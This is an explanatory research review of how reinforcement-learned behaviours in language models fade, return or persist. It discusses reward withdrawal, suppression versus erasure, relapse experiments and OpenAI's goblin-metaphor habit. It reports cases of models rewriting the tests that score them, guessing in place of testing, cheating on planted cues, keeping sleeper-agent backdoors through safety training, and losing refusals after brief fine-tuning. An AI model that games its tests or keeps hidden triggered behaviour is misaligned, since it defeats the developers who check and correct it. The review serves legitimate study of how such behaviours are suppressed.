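In some training runs, a behaviour that reward hadn't established declined when it earned less than its alternatives. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model learning to solve programming problems could also rewrite the tests that scored it. It often tried to, but its own solution usually couldn't pass the new tests, so these attempts earned little reward. The model then rewrote tests less often and wrote more genuine solutions, until it found a kind of rewrite that did earn reward.

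In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a 35-billion-parameter model tools for running code and trained it to decide whether a program was correct. In one diagnostic run, they rewarded only the verdict, and the model largely lost the useful habit of calling those tools. Its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to below one, and the share of attempts with no tool call rose from 45% to above 70%. Reward kept rising, but accuracy on separate validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%.

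Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, a model that rejected every program without looking would be right 85% of the time. The reward did not penalise testing, which the developers wanted, but testing could still disappear because guessing earned at least as much reward on these problems. A developer who stops rewarding a behaviour needs to check which behaviours the remaining reward reinforces.

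*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) comes closer to the full sequence. Its networks first learned rules of conduct from humans, then entered a sandbox that rewarded only completing the task. Without replay (continued training on stored earlier experience), the networks ended with at least a 99.9% probability of violating the rules in every condition. At the highest learning rate, the reversal was already visible at the first recorded checkpoint, after each situation had come up about 0.35 times on average.

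A network with full replay stayed close to its learned policy. After 3,000 rounds, its average violation probability was 0.12, compared with 0.13 under the learned policy in the same situations. Policy-gradient fine-tuning normally keeps no old experience to replay, so it resembles the networks that lost the learned behaviour. But the comparison is loose, because these networks were trained in a simulated society and were not language models trained with GRPO.

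### Old actions under a new task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested how often a model still takes a learned action after its instructions change so that the action no longer helps. They took situations from recorded runs in three text environments covering household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong, and left the history and the available actions unchanged. For example, if the old task was to buy the blue version of a product and the new task is to buy the red one, choosing blue counts as persistence.

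Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO for 200 steps in each environment, with groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.01. The next table shows the share of answers that repeated the old action, and includes results from 800 steps of supervised training on the same model for comparison.

| Environment | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 1.4% | 12.6% | 21.1% |
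| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 0.5% | 2.6% | 10.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 10.0% | 34.8% | 8.6% |

Reinforcement learning increased persistence in all three environments. The increase was smaller than with supervised training in two of them and much larger in the shopping environment. The two methods used different data and different numbers of steps, so the table can't show which one causes more persistence in general.

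Restating the task does not fix the problem. In one example, a larger model with supervised training was holding a phone next to a drawer, and its new task was to put two phones in a safe. It restated the task correctly and then put the phone in the drawer.

Liu and colleagues also measured attention, or how much the model draws on each part of its input. After reinforcement learning, attention shifted from the words of the task toward the model's current surroundings. This is consistent with the model having learned to continue familiar sequences of actions, though attention weights are only indirect evidence of what determines an answer.

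These measurements cover a change of instructions without further training, so they don't show how quickly the old action would fade if the model trained on the new tasks. They do suggest that a model may keep taking an action after being told it is no longer useful, so the model could still be taking that action often when selective withdrawal begins.

Liu and colleagues reduced the effect by pairing some of the answers that had negative advantages with a different but similar task and lowering their probability there too. Persistence in the shopping environment ended at 28.4% instead of 34.8%, and was also lower in the other two environments. Success on unfamiliar types of task rose by 4 to 13 percentage points.

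### When reward no longer depends on the answer

A developer could also replace an informative reward with a random one. Answers would still earn points, so this isn't strictly total withdrawal, but the points would no longer favour any behaviour. According to the formulas for REINFORCE and GRPO, the joke rate would only drift randomly, as it would with chance differences in a reward model's scores.

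Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that training on random rewards can have a systematic effect. Random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of 500 maths problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, often did not show these gains. Before this training, the Qwen model wrote out code as part of its reasoning, without running it, in 65% of its answers. Even spurious rewards raised this share to over 90%.

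Their explanation is *clipping*, PPO's limit on how far one batch can change an output's probability in either direction, which GRPO shares. With the usual limit of 20%, the algorithm stops rewarding an output once its probability has risen by a fifth. This can never stop a very common output's probability from rising. If jokes have a probability of 0.9, their upper limit is 1.08, which is impossible to reach, while an ending with a probability of 0.1 reaches its limit at 0.12.

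In the one-logit example, the unfunny ending reaches that upper limit when the logit falls by 0.20. Further random rewards for it then have no effect, while random penalties still push it down, so the average push is back towards joking. Joking also has a limit on its rise, but the logit must rise by 0.25 to reach it, at which point the unfunny ending has dropped to 0.08. Random rewards push equally often in both directions, so the slightly closer limit on the fall protects the common behaviour. On this account, replacing the joke reward with coin flips would make the jokes slightly more common, if it had any consistent effect.

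The bias can arise only when the algorithm takes several gradient steps on one batch, because no probability has changed yet at the first step. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance.

Later papers dispute how much this explains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the Qwen models had already seen many of the test problems. They found that accurate rewards helped on newly generated arithmetic problems but random ones did not. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration v.s. Exploitation*, agree that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs less varied, but report that less variety alone doesn't improve results. These objections mostly concern the gains in maths scores. They don't rule out that clipping strengthens common habits, which is what matters for extinction.

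None of these studies first built a habit with informative rewards and then switched to random ones. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) does examine how a model's later learning is affected by a period of rewards that don't depend on its answers. It used pairs of copies of one language model. In each pair, one copy played a game in which its rewards depended on its answers, and the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both then learned a new task. The copy whose answers had mattered learned faster, and the other learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards.

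The same advantage appeared with separately trained starting models and in a larger model. If this holds more widely, a period of random rewards would do little harm to the joking assistant's later ability to learn summaries, compared with no reward.

### Where the probability goes when training only penalises

Selective withdrawal gives jokes negative advantages under GRPO, so it matters which alternatives gain probability when a joke becomes less likely. The one-logit example can't show this because it has only one alternative. Suppose instead that the assistant ends with a joke with probability 0.9, a summary with probability 0.09 and an abrupt stop with probability 0.01. Each ending has its own adjustable score, and the model converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax.

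If the model samples ending $y$ with an advantage of −1, the scores change by

$$\Delta z_y = -\alpha\,(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = \alpha\,\pi_v \quad \text{for every other ending } v$$

With a step size of 0.1, sampling a joke lowers the joke's score by 0.01, raises the summary's by 0.009 and raises the abrupt stop's by 0.001. Penalising jokes therefore favours whichever alternative was already more common. If the second most common ending were a pun that the scorer didn't count as a joke, puns would gain the most.

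Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on maths problems using only their wrong answers, making those answers less likely. The models improved whether they had one attempt at each problem or as many as 256, and often did as well as models trained with PPO or GRPO. Training only on correct answers improved results for a single attempt but worsened them for large numbers of attempts, because the answers became less varied.

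For extinction, this suggests that penalties can remove a common behaviour while keeping its alternatives available. The penalties must be selective, as in this experiment, which penalised only wrong answers. The uniform penalties that an outdated baseline creates after all reward is withdrawn would not have this effect.

### A length penalty switched on and off

Deng and colleagues' main training run is a rare example of a developer repeatedly adding and removing one part of a reward. The model's answers were growing so long that many attempts ran out of time. The researchers subtracted 0.6 from the reward of any answer that scored at least 0.9 and was longer than three-quarters of the group's top-scoring answers, provided that at least a quarter of the group shared the top score. The penalty was active for 20 steps at a time, starting at steps 90, 160 and 230, and off for the 50 steps between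 these periods.

During the off phases, length no longer affected the score directly, but other parts of training seemed to favour long answers. In a run without any length penalty, the median length grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens over 50 steps. The training had no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so neither can explain the growth. If the task reward still favours longer answers after a developer removes a length penalty, it will tend to undo the brevity that the penalty taught.

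Leaving the penalty on all the time caused a different problem. The median length fell from 25,900 tokens to 17,200 and then to 12,900. The share of faulty programs that the model broke peaked at 62.3% midway through this decline, then fell to 59.1%. The threshold for a long answer came from the current group, so it fell as the answers got shorter, and the pressure to shorten them continued. Deng and colleagues therefore alternated the two phases to leave room for longer attempts.

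This was a practical remedy rather than a controlled test of extinction. The researchers decided when to turn on the penalty by watching the reward curve, so the start of each phase depended on the run's progress. A controlled test would fix the schedule in advance and compare several runs with the penalty removed at different times.

### When training moves to other prompts

Most of the evidence on dropped prompts compares reinforcement learning with supervised training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less of their earlier abilities than models trained with supervision to similar performance on a new task. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so it tends to find solutions close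 to what the model already does, whereas supervised training can pull the model towards answers it would seldom have produced.

This implies that a joking habit should survive later reinforcement learning on programming better than it would survive supervised training on programs the model didn't write. But the abilities in question came from earlier general training, and a habit added later by a short period of reward may be more fragile.

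Reinforcement learning can restore abilities that earlier supervised training weakened. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained models on worked reasoning examples, then used reinforcement learning on maths problems. They tracked the average score on six benchmarks outside the training task, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and safety.

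| Model | Best score during supervised training | End of supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

The larger model recovered most of what it had lost and the smaller one about a third. On a card game that Jin and colleagues studied in more detail, recovery happened only when reinforcement learning started from a middle stretch of supervised training, when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems. Outside that range, the rewards were too one-sided for the model to learn much. The study measured abilities that supervised training had weakened, so it can't show how long a behaviour learned in an earlier round of reinforcement learning lasts.

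*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) follows a model that covers English and eight Indian languages through two rounds of reinforcement learning. In one of the tests, XQuAD, the model has to answer a question with a short phrase copied from a passage. In the first round, GRPO on maths, structured outputs, tool use and multiple-choice questions lowered the score on the Indian-language version by 19.3 points, while the English score rose by 11.7. In a separate first-round run that added instruction-following tasks in Indian languages, 32% of answers matched exactly instead of 13%.

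The researchers then trained this better model further with a new reward, from a judge model that compared whole answers. Neither version of the new reward specifically favoured copying a phrase from a passage. The score for such copying in one Indian language fell by about two-thirds in a single run, while the model got slightly better at following instructions about a supplied passage in the same language. A general loss of skill in that language therefore can't explain the decline.

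It also happened despite a KL penalty towards the model that had the skill. If the training prompts seldom asked for copied phrases, the penalty would have protected the skill only indirectly. If the prompts did ask for them, the judge may have preferred longer answers to short quotations, which would make this a case of selective withdrawal. Raj and colleagues suggest this preference as a possible explanation but did not measure it.

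A similar ambiguity affects their first round. When a group contained answers in both scripts, those in the Latin alphabet received 0.168 more reward on average, partly because tasks such as structured output accept English field names. Training on tasks unrelated to an old behaviour can still weaken it by rewarding a competing feature. For example, a scorer that gives concise programming answers more reward could make the joking assistant joke less in casual conversation, even if it never scored a joke.

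Raj and colleagues recovered most of the lost score by training the weakened model, with no reward, to match the earlier checkpoint's next-token probabilities.

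## Experiments on whether a suppressed behaviour can return

An assistant that no longer jokes may have lost the mechanism that produced the jokes, or may still have it intact but unused. Counting jokes can't distinguish the two, so researchers have to examine the model's internal state, or retrain it or change its prompts to see whether the jokes return. Most experiments of this kind use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, so their results apply to policy gradients only by inference. The two that include reinforcement learning used rewards aimed directly against the behaviour, which is a stronger intervention than withdrawing its reward.

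### Fast suppression and slow erasure

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, built a setting in which they knew exactly what a model had learned. Their training texts come from an artificial grammar with 24 symbols. Each text starts as a single symbol, which a rule replaces with a pair of symbols. Each of those is then replaced with a pair, and so on through four levels, giving a text of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six interchangeable rules at each level. Each pair can come from only one symbol, so anyone who knows the grammar can tell from the tokens which rules produced them.

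The researchers first trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on texts that used the full grammar. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training on texts that used only the other three. Training did not penalise the deleted rules, which were only absent from the later texts.

At first, deleted rules made up about half of the rules in the model's own texts. Their share fell to nearly zero at every level, starting with the lowest. The time this took grew roughly as $3^{\ell/2}$, where 3 is the number of rules kept and $\ell$ is the level, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one.

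To test whether the model still recognised the deleted rules, the researchers replaced a kept rule in a text with a deleted rule for the same symbol and compared the model's internal states for the two versions. The states stayed almost identical after the model had stopped using the deleted rules, and began to diverge only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the model could also predict the next token about as well as the grammar allows when given a context written in deleted rules.

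The learning rate $\eta$ affects the two processes differently. Because Adam's steps are roughly of size $\eta$, a steady push moves a weight by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, but random pushes that partly cancel move it by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a weight by a distance $d$ is therefore

$$t_{\text{steady}} \sim \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \sim \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

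Luo and colleagues trained at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. Suppression time followed the first formula and erasure time followed the second, so a tenfold lower learning rate makes suppression ten times slower and erasure a hundred times slower. This suggests that random drift, rather than continued pressure, erases the old rules. As a check, the researchers changed the training objective so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the internal representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

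Weight decay did not change how fast the rules were suppressed, but strong decay made erasure happen earlier. Pulling the weights towards their values before fine-tuning delayed erasure, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run. Even then, the deleted rules did not return, although the old weights had produced them half the time. A small change in the weights was enough to suppress the rules, and the fine-tuning gradient maintained that change against the pull.

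The same separation appeared in a 34-million-parameter model trained on documents that mixed English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well within 100 steps, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only later. The separation appeared only in some cases in coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a single formatting style.

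#### What carries over to policy gradients

Luo and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. Suppression was fast in their experiments partly because every training text demonstrated the alternative behaviour. When reward is selectively withdrawn, the model has to sample the alternative itself, which can take far longer if the old behaviour is saturated.

Noisy updates are enough to cause erasure, and rewards also produce them, but reinforcement learning usually takes much smaller steps than the grammar experiments, whose main learning rate was 0.0001. At a learning rate of 0.000001, random drift over 1,000 steps would move a weight by about 0.00003, a third of a single step at 0.0001. A steady push over the same 1,000 steps would move the weight by 0.001. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but an ordinary run could plausibly suppress a joking habit without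 coming close to erasing what supports it.

Total withdrawal of reward under GRPO without a KL penalty should leave the behaviour unchanged, because the updates contain no noise when every advantage is zero. If the prompts that elicit the behaviour are dropped from training instead, updates on other prompts still add noise, so a very long run could weaken the behaviour even though no update targets it.

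### How quickly a lost behaviour comes back

If a behaviour is gone completely, teaching it again should take as long as it did the first time. Luo and colleagues tested this by retraining the grammar model on the full set of rules, starting from different points in the fine-tuning. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the model's choices again.

When retraining started after suppression but before erasure, the network relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learned them, and the advantage was largest for the top-level rules. Psychologists call the equivalent in animals rapid reacquisition. After erasure, only the top-level rules still had an advantage. The bottom-level rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because an untrained network learns them within a few steps, whereas the fine-tuned network first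 has to undo the suppression. These relearning times come from a single random seed.

Relearning also became slower while the representations were still intact, because continued fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less likely. This effect should be stronger in policy-gradient training, because a reward can act only on jokes that the model samples, whereas supervised retraining supplies examples of the old behaviour. In the one-logit example, if jokes start earning a point again, the joke rate takes more than nine times as long to reach one half from 0.1% as from 1%. The example tracks only the current joke rate, so it predicts no rapid reacquisition. Relearning would even be slower than the original learning if selective withdrawal had pushed the rate below its level before the habit formed. Any faster return in a language model would have to come from something that the joke rate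 doesn't measure, such as intact representations.

In the bilingual model, such an advantage shrank as English-only training continued. After 100 steps, the model regained its French almost immediately, but after 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model trained only on English.

#### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) define *spurious forgetting* as a fall in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge in place. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, including their birthdays and employers, and then on questions about the same people. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

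Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To test whether the model still had the old facts, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout the run, trained each for one pass through half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the held-out half was close to 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and still 96% for the model at the end of the run. The retraining hadn't included the answers to those questions, so the model must have kept them. The fall was measured on the first token of each answer and the recovery on the whole answer, but the whole answer is harder to get right, so the change of measure can't have produced the recovery.

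The first 150 steps of the new training changed the weights mostly in the same directions as the original question training, while later steps moved them in other directions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the early steps undid the model's way of applying its knowledge to questions. Freezing the lowest layers during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

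Refusals showed a similar pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused every harmful request in a standard test. After ten passes through ten examples that recast it as a fully obedient assistant, it refused none. Ten passes through ten refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. This suggests that a few examples of jokes might revive the joking assistant's habit after it seems to have gone, but all of this training was supervised rather than policy-gradient.

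#### A loss that reverses without retraining

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows that old knowledge can return even if training never revisits it. The model first learned two sets of facts, A and B, and then trained only on new facts whose answers resembled those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined for good. When the new answers resembled those in both sets, recall declined slowly instead.

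They explain the collapse with a small network that links a key (whom a fact is about) to a value (the answer). Each key is a mixture of a part $\mu$ that all keys share and a part $e_i$ of its own:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

In this formula $\alpha$ is the weight of the shared part, not a step size. Because of the shared part, training on a new fact also changes the internal state $h_a$ of every old fact. To a close approximation,

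$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error gradient on the new facts. If the new answers all lie in one region of the vocabulary, their errors point the same way, and all the old facts shift together towards that region. The model can then no longer give the answers to A, but the differences between one old fact and another remain.

The network also has a normalisation layer, which rescales every internal state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it leaves less of that length for the part specific to each fact. This eventually interferes with the new facts too, so training reverses the shift, and A becomes readable again. But small changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the lasting decline. Without normalisation, the old facts never recovered. Subtracting the common shift from a transformer's internal states eliminated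 the collapse, which is good evidence that the shift caused it.

If a scorer rewards summaries on every prompt, the updates should also have much in common, so the loss of jokes could be largely a shared shift that later training can easily reverse. I would not expect the shift to reverse by itself. In Palit and colleagues' account, it reverses only when it interferes with what the model is still learning, and suppressing jokes need not interfere with learning to write summaries.

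### Retraining after reinforcement learning

The most direct evidence on policy gradients comes from *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* by He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied advantage collapse. They first taught models to cheat by supervised training on 2,000 examples, most of which contained a cue such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen a particular wrong answer. After this training, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, followed such cues on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer, up from 26.1%.

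They then suppressed the cheating in several ways. One was supervised training on correct worked answers to questions with cues. Another was GRPO with a reward of +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one, which combined a rewarded alternative with an explicit penalty. Their method, PEARL, is a version of GRPO that also makes the model continue from partly finished cheating answers. They then trained copies of each resulting model on either 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples or 2,000 new examples of cheating. The table gives the share of questions on which GPT-OSS-20B cheated.

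| Suppression method | After suppression | After unrelated training | After training on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL had the lowest rate of cheating at the end of both tests, but also at the start. The unrelated training roughly doubled the odds of cheating for all three methods. Training on cheating raised the log-odds by about 2.2 for supervised training, 2.1 for GRPO and 2.6 for PEARL. So PEARL's advantage in this experiment came from deeper suppression, not greater resistance to retraining.

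The log-odds had risen by 1.9 when the model first learned to cheat, also from 2,000 examples. If the two rounds of training used similar settings, the cheating came back about as fast as it was first learned, or slightly faster, which is at most weak evidence of rapid reacquisition.

Results differed on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Supervised training held up best against 2,000 examples of cheating, and GRPO without prior supervised training did not suppress the cheating at all, leaving it at 74.8%. Before suppression, this model gave the true answer to only 9.7% of questions with cues. If all the questions had been equally hard, two-thirds of GRPO's groups of four would have contained no true answer to reward. Unrelated reasoning training then cut this model's cheating to 5.2%, so training on other material can also remove an unwanted behaviour.

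In another experiment, He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to ordinary questions 29.5% of the time. This behaviour had no single trigger, so they trained against it with general safety data. The GRPO and PEARL versions below began with a short round of supervised training.

| Suppression method | Harmful answers after suppression | After 18,000 more insecure-code examples |
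|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | below 2% |

Here reinforcement learning did make the suppression harder to reverse. The odds of a harmful answer more than quadrupled when the behaviour had been suppressed by supervised training, but only doubled when it had been suppressed with GRPO. Training on unrelated reasoning examples barely changed the rate of harmful answers.

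These experiments measure what happens to a suppressed behaviour when researchers train the model on it again or on something else. The models had learned their behaviour from examples and were rewarded for better answers throughout the suppression, so the results don't show whether a behaviour learned from reward would return after that reward had stopped.

### How much of a relapse is really a relapse

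A suppressed behaviour may increase after unrelated training because the suppression has worn off, or because the new training would increase the behaviour in any model, including one that never underwent suppression. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) includes a control that helps distinguish between these explanations.

They also studied models that adopt an answer because the prompt suggests it. Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the suggestion. Three of the four methods they compared train the model, when it sees the suggestion, to match the answers, internal activations or attention patterns it produces without it. The fourth, *rate matching*, uses reinforcement learning. It samples 128 answers with the suggestion and 128 without, and rewards answers that bring the two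 rates of choosing the suggested option closer together.

After suppression, they fine-tuned every model, along with the original models, for 125 steps on harmless instruction data. The table shows how often a wrong cue changed an answer that the model had got right without it.

| Training before the harmless data | Gemma-2-2B, before | Gemma-2-2B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
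|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.0% | 58.9% | 55.5% | 69.9% |
| Matching answers | 11.6% | 18.5% | 35.0% | 49.2% |
| Matching activations | 24.1% | 33.0% | 23.6% | 43.4% |
| Matching attention | 25.7% | 36.3% | 27.4% | 42.7% |
| Rate matching (reinforcement learning) | 9.1% | 19.9% | 4.2% | 19.2% |

After subtracting the original models' increases, shown in the first row, rate matching lost 2% of its improvement on Gemma and 1% on Llama. Without this correction, the losses would appear to be 27% and 29%. None of the methods shows a clear relapse on Gemma by the corrected measure. The largest corrected loss was 16%, for matching activations on Llama, which was within the uncertainty between seeds.

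The control explains less of the apparent relapse when the change is measured in odds. For Llama, the odds of following a wrong cue rose more than fivefold after rate matching, but less than twofold in the original model. Log-odds are the better measure of how far training has moved a policy, as in the one-logit example, but they are very sensitive at low rates, and 4.2% is only about five of the 119 test questions. Gupta and colleagues planned neither the subtraction nor the log-odds comparison in advance, and they ran the original models only once. I would conclude that much of the apparent relapse is a general effect of the new training, but not that the suppression is permanent.

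The doubled odds of cheating in GPT-OSS-20B may have a similar cause, since the comparison above covers only models that had undergone suppression.

### Contexts that training never reaches

A behaviour can also return because the context changes, with no further training. Suppose the assistant has a separate joke rate $p_c$ and logit $z_c$ for every context $c$, and that training samples context $c$ with probability $d(c)$. Under selective withdrawal, the average update per sample is

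$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_c] = -\alpha\, d(c)\, p_c\,(1-p_c)$$

If $d(c)$ is zero, training does not directly update the joke rate in that context, as with dropped prompts. An assistant that stopped joking during training on tax questions might therefore still joke in a casual conversation. Psychologists call the equivalent in animals renewal.

The Countdown-Code models nearly stopped exploiting their loophole once the prompt no longer described it, and they might start again if a user's prompt described it. The earlier *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that models trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger kept that behaviour through later safety training.

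Gupta and colleagues measured this dependence on context by moving the cue, which always came before the question in training. On Llama, matching activations reduced harmful cue following by 93% when the cue came before the question, but by only 7% when it came at the end of the prompt. Rate matching generalised better, with reductions of 97% and 62%. On Gemma, its reduction fell from 92% to 38%, and much of the remaining reduction came from a new preference for answering D.

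Reinforcement learning made the cue much less effective but did not remove the part of the model that carries it. The researchers reset a few attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text, to the values they have without the cue. This corrected 91% of the remaining errors in the Gemma model trained with rate matching and 81% in the Llama one, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

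Suppression doesn't always depend so heavily on context. Luo and colleagues had their fine-tuned grammar model complete texts whose first half was written partly with deleted rules. The model almost always used the kept rules, even though fine-tuning had never included such beginnings. It used deleted rules in a few per cent of cases at the top level, where the two halves join.

The context also includes what the model has already written. Suppose the assistant now begins a joke in only 0.1% of its answers, but still finishes 95% of the jokes it begins. In 10,000 training answers, it would begin about ten jokes, so training would hardly affect whether it finishes them. A user who pasted in the beginning of a joke could still get the punchline almost every time.

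PEARL addresses this gap by storing old examples of the unwanted behaviour, cutting them off at random points, and training the model on how it continues. The stored text receives no gradient, and each continuation is scored only against others from the same starting point. He and colleagues compared PEARL with ordinary GRPO, using 24 answers per prompt for each. GRPO generated all 24 from the start of the prompt, while PEARL generated 8 from the start and 8 from each of two partial answers. After further training on insecure code, the PEARL-trained model still gave fewer harmful answers than the GRPO-trained one, so extra samples from the start of the prompt did not make up for the missing contexts.

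## A case from deployed models: OpenAI's goblin metaphors

In most of the experiments so far, researchers deliberately trained a behaviour into a model, whereas ChatGPT acquired one by accident. It increasingly compared things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces this habit to a reward that the company had introduced for another purpose. OpenAI later removed the reward, so this is a rare public account of a developer withdrawing a reward that had shaped a widely used product.

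### A reward for playfulness

OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include both words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. The habit may be older than GPT-5.1, since Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year.

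The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and a second investigation found them concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its prompt told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives the increase under Nerdy between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as 3,881%, or roughly fortyfold.

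The prompt explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit from one model to the next. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

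The 76.2% is a share of datasets. It doesn't measure how much higher answers with creature words scored, and the size of that difference affects how fast the habit grows. The scorer may also have scored playful answers higher in general, and those happened to mention goblins more often, but training would reinforce the goblins either way.

### Spread beyond the personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked the words during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

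We would expect the rates to rise by equal proportions if training had changed something that both conditions share. At low rates, the odds of a mention almost equal its probability, so doubling the rate adds about 0.69 to the logit whether the rate starts at 2% or at 0.02%. A model with a separate logit for each context would have shown no increase without the prompt, because the reward never applied there.

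Another part of the training could have raised both rates. A run without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI doesn't describe one. It says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the personality training.

If the transfer is real, rewarding Nerdy answers without goblins might also have reduced goblins everywhere else. OpenAI does not report trying this.

### The loop through supervised data

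Later models can also pick up a habit by training on an earlier model's outputs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's usual procedure as supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, written by humans or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning. The goblin report describes how this can become a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a tic, and the tic becomes more common in the model's outputs. Developers then use some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic more common still.

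Supervised training has no reward to withdraw. In the one-logit example, with $y = 1$ for an answer that mentions a goblin, each training example changes the logit by

$$\Delta z = \alpha\,(y - p)$$

This is the REINFORCE update with an advantage fixed at 1. If a share $q$ of the examples mention goblins, the average change is $\alpha(q - p)$, so the model's goblin rate moves towards $q$ and stays there. The old answers stay in the dataset, and training pushes the model to imitate each one.

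Suppose 10% of a model's answers mention goblins. These answers score well, so the developer is twice as likely to keep them for the next training set as other answers. Goblins then appear in about 18% of that set, and a new model trained on it learns to mention them at that rate without ever being rewarded for it.

If the developer now removes the reward and selects the new model's answers without regard to goblins, about 18% of the next set will also mention goblins, and the rate would stay the same from one model to the next. If human writers who never mentioned goblins supplied half of each set, the rate would halve with each generation, to 9% and then 4.5%. Filtering out the goblin examples would bring $q$ to zero immediately.

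These percentages are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones. It searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. But OpenAI doesn't report training a copy of the model without those examples, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from them.

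OpenAI also mentions preference data, which record which of two answers was judged better and which developers use to train reward models. If the preferred answers often mention goblins, a new reward model may learn to reward goblin mentions even after the developer has deleted the original reward. A KL penalty would also help preserve the habit if the reference model already had it.

### What OpenAI withdrew, and when

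| Change | When | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Retired the Nerdy personality | Mid-March 2026 | The prompts the model receives in ChatGPT |
| Removed the reward that favoured creature words | No date given | Later training |
| Filtered out training data with creature words | No date given | Later training |
| Added an instruction to Codex | By 28 April 2026 | The prompt GPT-5.5 receives in Codex |

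GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with this model, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI employees noticed this as soon as they began testing the model in Codex.

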